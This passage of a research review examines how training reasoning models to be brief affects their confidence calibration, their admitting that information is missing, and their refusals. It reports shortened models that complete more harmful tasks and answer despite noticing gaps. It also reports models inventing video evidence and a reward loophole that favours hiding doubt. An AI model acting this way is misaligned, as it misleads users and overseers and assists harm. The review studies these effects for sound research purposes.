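Other studies found that more reasoning can increase overconfidence. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort. Higher effort improved accuracy and calibration on average. But on questions a model got wrong at every effort level, expected calibration error (ECE) was higher at high effort than at low effort, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

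Accuracy on these questions is zero, so their expected calibration error (ECE) equals the model's average confidence. On this evidence, a model that reasons less would state its most persistent errors with slightly less confidence.

That would not necessarily mean fewer confident errors, because a shortened model may also make new mistakes. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and states at least 90% confidence on 70% of those errors, which gives 14 confident errors. If a shortened version gets 30 wrong and is that confident on 60% of them, it makes 18. The user then sees more confident errors, even though they are a smaller share of all errors.

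In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to guess the confidence level that experts had assigned to each of 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the experts' confidence by 6% with no thinking and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 thinking tokens. On expert classifications of possible causes of cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

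This is weak evidence about confidence in errors because the models estimated experts' confidence rather than reporting confidence in their own answers. A model could estimate "very high" but have low confidence in that estimate. The increase also happened within a few hundred tokens, whereas length penalties usually shorten traces that run to thousands.

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue that calibration can be worst at an intermediate amount of reasoning. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, and varied how much reasoning the prompt asked for. ECE was 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with two or three sentences, 0.050 with a step-by-step solution and 0.015 with the fullest reasoning. Only 42% of the responses in the whole study were usable.

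These ECE figures are also inconsistent with the rest of the paper's results. ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall figure but not in ECE:

$$\left| \text{conf} - \text{acc} \right| = \left| \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \big( \text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m) \big) \right| \le \text{ECE}$$

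Yet the paper reports an overall gap of 0.49 with no reasoning and about 0.25 with the fullest reasoning. By this measure, the model was most overconfident when it didn't reason and least overconfident when it reasoned most, which favors long reasoning.

Hiremath and Hiremath propose that a model settles on a first guess, writes sentences that fit it, and becomes more confident because the result is coherent. This is still plausible, but their mathematical argument assumes that later reasoning never changes the first guess, so it can't show how often models do this in practice.

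### How both findings can be true

Much of the conflict disappears if we look at confidence and accuracy separately. For a model that is overconfident throughout, ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Mei and colleagues found that moving from low to high effort on GPQA raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. Average confidence must then have risen by about 5 points, which is within the 2 to 7 point rise on questions the models never got right.

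So more effort seems to have raised confidence by a similar amount in both cases, and calibration improved where accuracy rose faster. Conversely, a model that reasons less could become slightly less confident but worse calibrated, because its accuracy falls more than its confidence.

This makes the type of question important. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares models built on the same base model: an ordinary model, one that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and Skywork-32B, which is the second model after further reinforcement learning. SimpleQA consists of questions about obscure facts.

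| Model | AIME 2024 and 2025: accuracy / ECE | GPQA-Diamond: accuracy / ECE | SimpleQA: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% / 0.752 | 39.4% / 0.411 | 5.3% / 0.623 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.7% / 0.240 | 62.6% / 0.217 | 7.3% / 0.702 |
| Skywork-32B | 51.3% / 0.183 | 63.6% / 0.174 | 6.8% / 0.624 |

Calibration improved greatly in mathematics and science, where a model can work out an answer it doesn't already know. On SimpleQA, reasoning training added few correct answers, and the distilled model became more overconfident, partly because it attempted many questions that the ordinary model declined. On the questions from SimpleQA and another factual test that all three models attempted, the distilled model's expected calibration error (ECE) was still higher, at 0.640 compared with 0.591 for the ordinary model.

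On TriviaQA, however, which also tests knowledge, Yoon and colleagues found the same distilled model better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart, so a simple division between knowledge and derivation doesn't fit all the evidence. The difference may be whether the model can recall enough to test its answer. In one of their examples, the model answers "Cleisthenes" to a question about ancient Athens. Its confidence rises when it recalls that Cleisthenes also created the council of 500, drops when it considers Pericles instead, and recovers when it rejects him. A model that gets only 7% of SimpleQA right will rarely be able to recall a second fact that could rule its answer out, so more reasoning may only make a wrong guess sound better supported.

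Calibration also depends on how the model reflects. Mei and colleagues gave finished traces to a fresh copy of each model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. A neutral request slightly worsened average calibration, while a request to look for flaws improved it, especially on SimpleQA. Claude was an exception and became more overconfident on review. In general, though, looking for flaws seems to help calibration more than rereading does. Since most reflection after a first answer is confirmatory, a length penalty could reduce overconfidence if it removed mostly rereading, but it would probably increase overconfidence if it removed the search for alternatives.

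None of these studies trained a model to write less, and training could affect confidence in a way that a smaller budget doesn't. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues found that models state higher confidence after shorter traces. This is reasonable for an ordinary reasoning model, whose shorter traces are more often correct. But a length penalty shortens traces on hard questions too. If the model still treats a short, smooth trace as a sign of an easy question, its confidence will rise even though it is no more likely to be right, and a reward for correctness and brevity does not correct this.

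This explanation is untested, but stated confidence can change even when the reasoning stays the same. Rodionov and colleagues changed it by putting irrelevant text before identical traces.

### Do hedging words carry information?

Shortened models use fewer words such as "maybe" and "wait". Whether this matters for confidence depends on whether those words distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined this in 15,282 traces from 15 models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, some of which also process images. They had GPT-4o mark whether each trace showed certain behaviours, then calculated what they call lift:

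$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

Two of the behaviours, acknowledging uncertainty and showing calibrated confidence, are easy to confuse. A trace does the first if it expresses doubt anywhere, and the second if the certainty it expresses matches the strength of its reasoning. A model that writes "maybe" at every step does only the first.

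Hard questions produce both more doubt and more errors, so Nyandwi and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They sampled eight attempts at each of 250 MATH-500 problems from both a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and an ordinary version. The table shows lift in percentage points.

| Behaviour | All text-only models | Same question, reasoning version | Same question, ordinary version |
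|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Considering alternatives | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

For the reasoning version, attempts that contained expressions of doubt were about as likely to be right as those that didn't. Calibrated confidence was a much better predictor of correctness, but it was no more common in reasoning models than in ordinary ones.

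The result for calibrated confidence may be partly circular, because GPT-4o had access to the correct answer while labelling. This could have led it to label a confident trace as overconfident simply because the answer was wrong. Among text-only models, 99.6% of traces labelled as calibrated were correct, so the label may indicate little more than whether the answer was correct.

Nyandwi and colleagues note that the label rarely appeared on lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong. This suggests that the label also reflects the quality of the reasoning. But the same judge, shown the same answer, also identified the lucky guesses. The finding about doubt is more reliable, because spotting the phrase "I'm not sure" doesn't require knowing the answer.

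Still, a yes-or-no label for doubt is the same whether a response contains one "maybe" or forty. Reasoning models expressed doubt in 25% to 85% of their responses, depending on the benchmark, so its presence alone reveals little. Its amount and timing may be more informative. Hassid and colleagues found several times as many words like "wait" in incorrect traces as in correct ones, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that late reversals were more common in wrong attempts.

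Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment is more informative about stated confidence. Removing the hedges made the model's confidence less well calibrated (higher ECE) but better at separating right answers from wrong ones (higher AUROC). On TriviaQA, the model then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. Most answers at 95% were right. Most at 65% were wrong, so the model was overconfident, but a developer could correct this by replacing 65% with the actual success rate of those answers.

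Removing alternatives and backtracking lowered AUROC. Raising or lowering all the confidence percentages together can't fix this, because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. Losing the hedges therefore seems less serious than losing the reasoning behind them.

Hedging may also help a model reach the right answer. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which a model imitates a copy of itself that has seen the solution. With the solution in its prompt, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote 1,873 tokens per answer instead of 13,054, and 8.8 hedging words instead of 182.5, so it hedged about a third as often per token.

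They then fine-tuned the original model on 800 of these confident, correct traces, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. After fine-tuning on 800 correct traces written without access to the solution, it scored 51.0%. The confident traces also left out most of the search for an answer, so the missing hedges may not have caused the drop.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a closer test, in which a model generated its own training traces after being told not to express doubt. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 800 correct traces lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 6.7%, a difference of only two problems out of 30.

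Some hedging is redundant, however. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO, the model used fewer hedging words and its accuracy on two other mathematics tests stayed about the same. In GRPO, the model writes without seeing the solution, so a brief, confident attempt earns a reward only if the answer is right. This safeguard remains when a length penalty is added, but is absent when the model is trained to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the solution. None of these experiments measured stated confidence.

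### An experiment that would settle the matter

The experiment needs three versions of one reasoning model: the original, one trained further with a reward for correctness alone, and one trained the same way but with a length penalty added. The second version is essential because reinforcement learning may change confidence even without a length penalty. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that rewarding only correct answers inevitably makes a model overconfident. In *Thinking Out Loud*, however, Skywork-32B was better calibrated than the model it started from.

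Researchers would then ask all three mathematics, science and factual questions that the training didn't include, and ask for their confidence after each answer. They should word the request for confidence in more than one way, since the wording changed the size of the effect in Rodionov and colleagues' test. None of the training rewards should depend on stated confidence.

The study should report average confidence on wrong answers and also the share of all questions that a model gets wrong with at least 90% confidence, since that share matters most to a user. The average may have little room to rise, because the models that Mei and colleagues tested often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. ECE and AUROC would show whether the model's percentages are too high or whether it has become worse at recognising its doubtful answers.

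*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* suggests that calibration training works by making better use of a signal the model already has. If the penalised model's AUROC held up, this kind of training might restore its calibration without lengthening the traces. If AUROC fell, the model might need the missing checks to identify which answers are doubtful.

Researchers should also separate errors that both trained versions make from errors that only the penalised version makes. With several attempts per question, they could use half of the attempts to sort the questions and the other half to measure confidence, so that chance failures don't distort the comparison. New errors would be tolerable for many uses if the model stated them with low confidence, but stating them at 95% would confirm the worry about confident wrong answers.

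The test would have to be much larger than AIME, which has 30 problems a year. Suppose 60% of the control model's errors have a stated confidence of at least 90%. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting a rise to 70% would require about 350 errors from each model. If the models answer 80% of questions correctly, that would take roughly 1,800 questions.

Finally, each trained version could read the other's reasoning trace and state its confidence in the answer, which would help identify the cause. If both were more confident after reading the short traces, the cause would be the missing text. If the penalised model were more confident whichever trace it read, training would have changed how it judges reasoning, and letting it reason for longer might not help.

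## Do shortened models admit less often that they do not know?

Some questions can't be answered as asked. In an example from *AbstentionBench*, a user says their dog was prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but doesn't mention her weight. The useful response is to ask for the weight, because a dose stated with 40% confidence would not help much.

A length penalty could make a model less likely or more likely to say that a weight is missing from the problem. The model might stop reasoning before it notices the omission. But it might also notice, say so and stop, when in a longer trace it would have gone on to assume a weight.

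### Long reasoning rarely ends in "I don't know"

Reasoning models were bad at abstaining even before they were trained to think less. *AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, which were made unanswerable by deleting the facts needed to solve them.

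Longer thinking didn't reliably make models abstain more often. When the researchers stopped one of the models, s1.1-32B, at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose with the limit. But with higher limits it abstained about as often on one set of unanswerable word problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed. Cutting an existing model's reasoning short therefore doesn't seem to make it abstain less, although training a model to be brief might.

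They also tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, and found that it abstained less often after the stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded checkable answers. We would expect this, because the reward is never higher for "I don't know" than for a guess.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, measured how much models write when a question can't be solved. They removed one necessary number from each of 582 grade-school problems and compared the models' responses with their responses to the originals.

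| Model | Tokens, original problem | Tokens, number missing | Abstained, number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

The first two are ordinary models, and they wrote about the same amount whether or not the number was missing. The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when it was missing, and most of them abstained less often. They reread the question, guessed what the user meant and expressed doubt about their own reasoning. When Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 "What is the value of a?" with no other information, it generated thousands of tokens of reasoning and answered 2.

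o1 is an exception. It abstained more often than any of the five ordinary models in the study, so a model can reason at length and still admit that a problem has no solution.

### Models often notice the gap and answer anyway

A model may fail to abstain because it did not detect that information was missing, or because it detected this and answered anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the two cases by using a language model to analyze the reasoning traces.

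R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected the missing information in 45.3% of unanswerable questions but abstained on only 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. Both models abstained in only about 40% of the cases where they had detected the problem.

Other studies found the same mismatch. In *AbstentionBench*, reasoning traces expressed uncertainty that the final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so. So doubt in a trace is a poor substitute for abstention. Nyandwi and colleagues found that reasoning training consistently makes models write more about their uncertainty, but the same kind of training reduced abstention in *AbstentionBench*.

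Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models usually first mentioned the missing information within about the first quarter of the trace. If training removed only the text after that point, the model would still have what it needed to abstain. But training can change the whole trace, including whether the model looks for missing information at all.

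### What happened to models trained to be brief

In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng and colleagues tested shortened models on questions paired with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. A response counts as truthful if it acknowledges that the answer is missing. They compared each shortened model with the model it started from, using the same prompts.

Most of the shortened models in the table were trained with L1's token-budget method. Thinkless uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to think at length, and O1-Pruner fine-tunes a model to write shorter solutions.

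| Starting model | Method | Tokens before / after | Truthful before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1-Exact | 1,125 / 395 | 51.0% / 34.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1-Max | 1,125 / 409 | 51.0% / 36.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Thinkless | 487 / 691 | 53.2% / 36.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | L1-Exact | 373 / 362 | 60.2% / 56.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | L1-Max | 373 / 343 | 60.2% / 58.4% |
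| Qwen3-8B | L1-Exact | 523 / 373 | 75.8% / 79.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | L1-Max | 523 / 326 | 75.8% / 76.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | O1-Pruner | 497 / 383 | 67.4% / 73.0% |

The three small models in the table lost 14 to 17 points, falling from recognising about half of the unanswerable questions to about a third. The larger models show no consistent loss. Across all 21 comparisons in the study, which also cover prompting and other methods, the score fell in 10 and rose in 11. No model with 7 billion or more parameters lost more than 4 points.

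Some of the small differences are probably due to chance. Every score is a multiple of 0.2 points, which is consistent with a test of 500 questions, and a difference of 3 or 4 points on a test that size means little. The drops in the small models are much too large to be due to chance.

The test also contains only unanswerable questions, so a model that always said "the passage doesn't say" would score 100%. Qwen3-8B's slight rise could reflect better judgement or just more caution.

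### Size, starting model or method?

These results are only weak evidence that model size explains the pattern, because just two of the starting models were small and the models also differ in other ways. Qwen3-8B was much better at recognising unanswerable questions to begin with, and its developers may have trained that behaviour more thoroughly. Size could still be the explanation, since a small model may have less capacity to keep a behaviour that its new training doesn't reward.

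The models also differed in how much L1-Exact shortened their responses to these questions. It cut length by 65% for DeepScaleR, 29% for Qwen3-8B and only 3% for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the result for that last model barely tests the effect of shortening.

Still, length can't be the whole explanation. Thinkless made responses 42% longer on this test, yet its score fell as far as L1's. Zeng and colleagues tested a model made by averaging the weights of existing models. Its responses shrank from 398 tokens to 95, but its score rose from 68.4% to 71.4%.

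Abstention may depend more on what the training rewarded than on how much text it removed. L1 was trained on mathematics problems that all had answers, so abstaining never earned a reward for correctness. Further training of this kind could weaken abstention even without a length penalty, as it seems to have done in Tülu 3. Zeng and colleagues had no control models trained for correctness alone, so their results show that some shortened models admit ignorance less often, but not that the length penalty caused it.

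### Refusing harmful requests

Shortening can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests even as it gets slightly better at recognising unanswerable questions. This happened to Qwen3-8B after L1-Exact training. Its rate of safe responses on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, fell from 68.8% to 58.8%. On a test of harmful tasks that require several steps and tools, the share it completed rose from 55.5% to 61.7%.

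DeepScaleR showed the reverse. Its score on unanswerable questions fell sharply, while its HarmBench score hardly moved, from 21.5% to 20.3%. A developer therefore can't test only whether a model refuses harmful requests, or only whether it declines unanswerable questions, and assume that the other behavior is intact.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the training may overwrite what the model learned about safety, or that the model may need the deleted text to consider whether a request is harmful. They tested neither explanation.

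They did show that a model can become briefer with smaller side effects. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response in a pair over the other. They took the pairs from two existing collections of human and AI preferences and kept only those in which the better response was also the shorter one.

On Qwen3-8B, this shortened reasoning by 19.3% on standard benchmarks, with no loss on GSM8K or MATH-500. The score on unanswerable questions fell slightly, from 75.8% to 75.0%, and the HarmBench score fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10 points for L1-Exact. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, responses to unanswerable questions became 38% shorter, and the share that were truthful rose from 60.2% to 63.4%.

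This training shortened responses less than L1 did, which may explain some of the difference. On the unanswerable questions, it shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by 14%, about half as much as L1-Exact did. On two sets of AIME problems, it made the reasoning slightly longer. It is also unclear from the study whether the benefit came from the choice of pairs or from the training method.

### Rewarding abstention as well as brevity

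Tsvilodub and colleagues trained models to abstain and to be brief at the same time. They began by comparing models with people, asking 83 people to mark each question "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable" before typing a response. People took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Reasoning models abstained less reliably than people and tended to write more on the unanswerable questions, though the evidence for that tendency was weaker.

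The comparison somewhat favours the people because they saw an example of each kind of question and had to decide first whether a question was answerable. The models had only a warning in the prompt that information might be missing.

The researchers then designed a reward, which they call SURE, to make a model stop once it has noticed a gap:

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \text{acc} - 0.5 \cdot \frac{n - k}{n}$$

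Here $\text{acc}$ is 1 if the model answers an answerable question correctly or abstains on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The trace has $n$ sentences, and sentence $k$ is the first statement that information is missing. If the first 1,000 tokens contain no such statement, the last term is zero.

Suppose a model notices a gap in sentence 10. It scores about 0.92 if it abstains after two more sentences, 0.625 if it abstains after 30 more, and 0.125 if it guesses after 30 more.

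Under this formula, a model that guesses without ever mentioning the gap scores 0.5, so a model that is going to guess anyway scores higher if it leaves its doubt out of the trace. Abstaining still scores higher than either kind of guess, which may be why this didn't become a visible problem. The model could also raise its score by mentioning the gap later, but the researchers found that the first mention stayed in roughly the same place in the 4-billion-parameter models and moved earlier in the 8-billion-parameter one.

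### Three rewards compared

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained three 4-billion-parameter models and one 8-billion-parameter model with each of three rewards. The first counted only correctness, including correct abstention. The second subtracted 0.0001 for each token beyond a minimum length (200 tokens for the smaller models, 512 for the larger). The third was SURE. The table gives averages, and its last column covers only the smaller models.

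| Reward | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in answering accuracy (points) | Extra tokens on unanswerable questions if told the task is important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 1,261 | 1,055 | | 293 |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 | 341 |
| Correctness and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 | 103 |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 | 354 |

All three rewards, including the plain length penalty, made the models abstain more on unanswerable questions, by 17.5 points on average. On questions from *AbstentionBench* with subjective wording or a false premise, the smaller models' abstention rate rose from 46% to 61% with SURE and to 73% with the plain length penalty.

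The length penalty lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 9 points. With the penalty, Qwen3-4B, for example, abstained on 87.2% of unanswerable questions and answered 62.8% of answerable ones correctly. With the reward for correctness alone, the figures were 72.8% and 76.8%. The penalty raised the first score by about as much as it lowered the second, so it may have made the model more inclined to abstain without making it better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

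SURE looks less impressive in the same breakdown than in the headline figures. Averaged over the four models, SURE led to 69.0% correct abstention and 72.9% correct answers, while rewarding correctness alone led to 70.9% and 76.1%. SURE's clearest advantage over the correctness-only reward is that it roughly halves the reasoning on unanswerable questions.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the models could still think longer when asked. When a prompt called the task very important and asked for detailed reasoning, the models trained with the plain penalty added far fewer tokens than the others, which the researchers interpret as a loss of flexibility. But these models started from much shorter traces, so their extra 103 tokens are about 42% of their usual length on unanswerable questions, while the original models' extra 293 tokens are about 23% of theirs. The penalised models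 did reason for longer when asked, but their traces were still much shorter than the other models'.

Stopping a model early is not enough to make it abstain well. The method from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* reads the model's internal state, halts the reasoning when the question seems unanswerable, and prompts the model to abstain. With this method, Qwen3-4B abstained correctly in 79.2% of cases, about the same as without it, and also declined a third of the answerable questions. After SURE training, the model abstained correctly in 83.4% of cases and declined 18.4% of the answerable questions.

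### Why a length penalty can push either way

These results seem to contradict the losses that Zeng and colleagues found in small models, but the training was very different. All three rewards that Tsvilodub and colleagues used gave full credit for a correct abstention, and about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would have been right more often than not. Length-controlled training typically uses only answerable mathematics problems, where abstaining gets no reward.

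A simplified calculation shows how the penalty works when abstention does earn a reward. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability $q$ that a question is unanswerable. If it abstains at once, it earns $q$ on average. If it tries to solve the question, it has a 90% chance of success when an answer exists, but pays 0.1 for an extra 1,000 tokens. Abstaining is better if

$$q > 0.9(1 - q) - 0.1$$

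which holds when $q$ is above about 42%. Without the length penalty, the threshold is about 47%. The penalty therefore encourages the model to abstain on questions that it thinks are probably answerable, and this could account for some of the accuracy that the penalised models lost.

Abstaining more can also shorten a model's reasoning, because the model can stop once it says that the question doesn't give enough information. Gu and colleagues trained two models on a mix of solvable problems and problems with missing information, with no length penalty. A correct abstention earned 1 point, and abstaining on a solvable problem lost 1 point. The models' abstention rates rose from 18.6% to 52.7% and from 21.1% to 63.6%, while their responses to unanswerable questions became 32% and 58% shorter.

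The habit seems to have carried over to hard problems that do have answers. On 450 olympiad-level problems, the trained Qwen3 model's average response shrank from 44,000 tokens to 34,800, and a language model judged that it hesitated unproductively 40% less often. It solved 86.9% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, compared with 86.4% before, a difference of only two problems. This suggests that the lost hesitation had done little to help the model solve problems.

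Gu and colleagues then added a length reward that applies only to failures. As in Kimi k1.5's reward, $\tilde{L}$ runs from 0 for the shortest response to 1 for the longest, but here only among failures of the same kind:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0.2(0.5 - \tilde{L}) & \text{if the question is unanswerable and the model answers it} \\ 0.2(\tilde{L} - 0.5) & \text{if the question is answerable and the model gets it wrong} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

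When the model fails, shorter responses score higher if the question is unanswerable, and longer responses score higher if it is answerable. Length does not affect the score of a correct response. The full method, Judge-Then-Solve, also makes the model write down whether the question is answerable before solving it, much as the people in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study had to.

| Model | Noticed the gap, before / after | Abstained, before / after | Correct on answerable questions, before / after |
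|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% / 88.7% | 18.6% / 88.5% | 91.8% / 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% / 72.9% | 21.1% / 72.4% | 97.5% / 93.4% |

After this training, the models abstained almost every time they noticed a gap in the question, using about 350 tokens instead of over 2,600. They also began declining to answer 5–8% of answerable questions, which is enough to explain their lower accuracy. Qwen3 still missed the gap in 27% of unanswerable questions, and cutting the text that comes after the model finds a gap can't help with those. The model would have to examine the question more carefully, which might take more tokens.

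Changing the prompt achieved part of the improvement without any training. When Gu and colleagues told the original models to check first whether any information was missing and otherwise to answer briefly, the models abstained on 52.7% and 65.8% of unanswerable questions, close to the rates from plain reinforcement learning.

### Inventing the missing evidence

Two models that abstain equally often may still fail in different ways. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) studied this with pairs of simulated physics videos. One video in each pair shows the outcome, such as which bin a ball lands in. In the other, a wall hides the outcome or the video ends too early. Other questions are about things that don't exist or can't be seen, such as the weight of the colour red.

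Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on about 30% of the unanswerable questions with both its default reasoning budget and a low one. Of the about 100 failures examined from each setting, 87% with the default budget and 96% with the low one contained an invented premise, meaning a claim about the video that the video didn't support.

In one such failure, the video hid an object's motion completely, but Gemini 2.5 Pro described the object entering from the right, hitting a wall at 3.2 seconds and bouncing back. A user would find this description more persuasive than a bare guess because it looks like evidence.

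The rise from 87% to 96% is suggestive at best. With samples this small, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and the study made several comparisons of this kind. The language model that classified the failures also saw the full reasoning trace for the default setting but only the final response for the low one. The extra text should have given it more chances to find an invention at the default setting, so this difference probably doesn't explain the rise, but it means the two settings were not judged on the same material. The comparison also changed only the budget, not the model.

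The effect of reasoning on abstention depended on the model family. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of the unanswerable questions with thinking switched on and 34% with it off. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL abstained less often than the ordinary version, on 29% of the questions compared with 38%. It expressed doubt before answering in 24% of the failures that the researchers examined, a higher share than any other model.

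The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the reasoning budget did. When Pramono and colleagues added an instruction to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention rate rose from 30% to 83%. With the low budget, it rose to 86%, and the model declined to answer only about 5% of the answerable questions.

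## Can reasoning be shortened while useful checks are kept?

A plain length penalty is the same for a check that catches an error as for an equally long one that repeats a correct sum. To keep the useful checks, a method needs a way to recognise them. Some methods compare the answers in a trace with the answer key, and others measure how each step changes the model's chance of giving the right answer. Methods that need less compute count reflective words or look up how similar checks turned out in the past.

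### Charging only for text after the right answer

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a penalty on whatever the model writes after it first states the correct answer. If the final answer is correct, the reward is

$$R(y) = R_C(y) - \lambda \, \frac{L(y) - L(y_{\text{first}})}{L(y)}$$

where $R_C$ is the reward for correctness and format, $L$ counts tokens, $y_{\text{first}}$ is the trace up to the first correct answer, and $\lambda$ is 1. A wrong final answer brings no length penalty. A program finds the first correct answer by matching the text against the answer key, so training needs the key but no judge model.

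Suppose a correct answer earns 1. A trace that gives the correct answer after 4,000 tokens and then uses 1,000 more to confirm it scores 0.8. If the answer at 4,000 tokens is wrong and the trace corrects it over the next 1,000, the trace scores 1, because nothing follows the first correct answer.

The model doesn't have the answer key, though, so it can't know which kind of check it is about to make. Suppose its first answer is right with probability $p$, a check would take up a share $s$ of the finished trace, and the check would fix a wrong answer with probability $c$. Stopping earns $p$ on average and checking earns $p(1-s) + (1-p)c$, so checking pays only if

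$$(1-p)\,c > p\,s$$

If the first answer is 90% likely to be right, a check that takes a tenth of the trace must fix more than 90% of errors to be worth making. Like a plain penalty, this penalty discourages checking most strongly on questions the model usually gets right. It can also be harsher. If the first answer is 60% likely to be right and the check is as long as the solution, the check must fix 75% of errors, compared with the 19% calculated earlier for the linear penalty. But this penalty doesn't apply to checks made before the model states any answer, which were about three quarters of all checks in the *ReasoningFlow* traces.

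The researchers first fine-tuned each model on short traces, either the shortest correct attempt out of eight or traces with their closing summaries removed. They then trained it on mathematics problems with the new reward. The Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned on traces without summaries gave 28% shorter responses across seven benchmarks. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 points (from 69.9% to 68.7%) in the detailed results, although the abstract gives the loss as 1.6 points. Qwen3-32B's responses became 40% shorter, and its accuracy fell by about 2.5 points.

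Training reduced accuracy mostly on the hardest problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped from 68.5% to 62.4% on AIME 2025, while on MATH-500 the model stayed just as accurate with half as many tokens. When Kang and colleagues simply stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its errors on MATH-500 more than doubled. The trained model therefore probably still corrected some of its mistakes on MATH-500, or made fewer to begin with.

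The new reward has only a small advantage over a crude token limit. Qwen3-8B scored 68.6% after training with a limit of 8,000 tokens and 69.0% after training with the new reward on the shortest attempts. Both averaged about 6,300 tokens. The researchers also counted how often each trace stated the correct answer and found fewer repeats. They did not count how often the model corrected a wrong answer, which would have shown directly whether the model kept its useful checks.

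### Crediting the stretch that fixes an error

Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage. If a model finds the right answer, reconsiders it and switches to a wrong one, training discourages the good reasoning along with the bad. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this switch "answer drift" in *Know When to Stop*. Their method, DASH, gives different parts of the trace different credit.

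DASH splits the trace wherever the model states a candidate answer and compares each candidate with the answer key. With the settings they used for GRPO, a token in a stretch between two candidates gets the advantage

$$a_t = \begin{cases} +|A_i| \cdot \max(\gamma^{k}, \gamma_{\min}) & \text{if the stretch ends in a right answer} \\ -|A_i| \cdot w(t) & \text{if it ends in a wrong one} \end{cases}$$

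Here $A_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage and $k$ is the number of stretches just before this one that also ended in a right answer. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, each further confirmation earns less credit, down to the floor $\gamma_{\min}$. The weight $w(t)$ grows from 1 to 3 over the course of a stretch that ends in a wrong answer. A trace that finds the right answer and then drifts away from it scores slightly higher than one that never finds it.

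In the rectangle example, the stretch of reasoning that replaces 12.34 with 12 would get full credit, and a recheck that restates 12 would get less. This is the most direct definition of a useful check among these methods, and it needs no judge model. It works only where a program can extract and mark intermediate answers, so it is mainly limited to mathematics and code.

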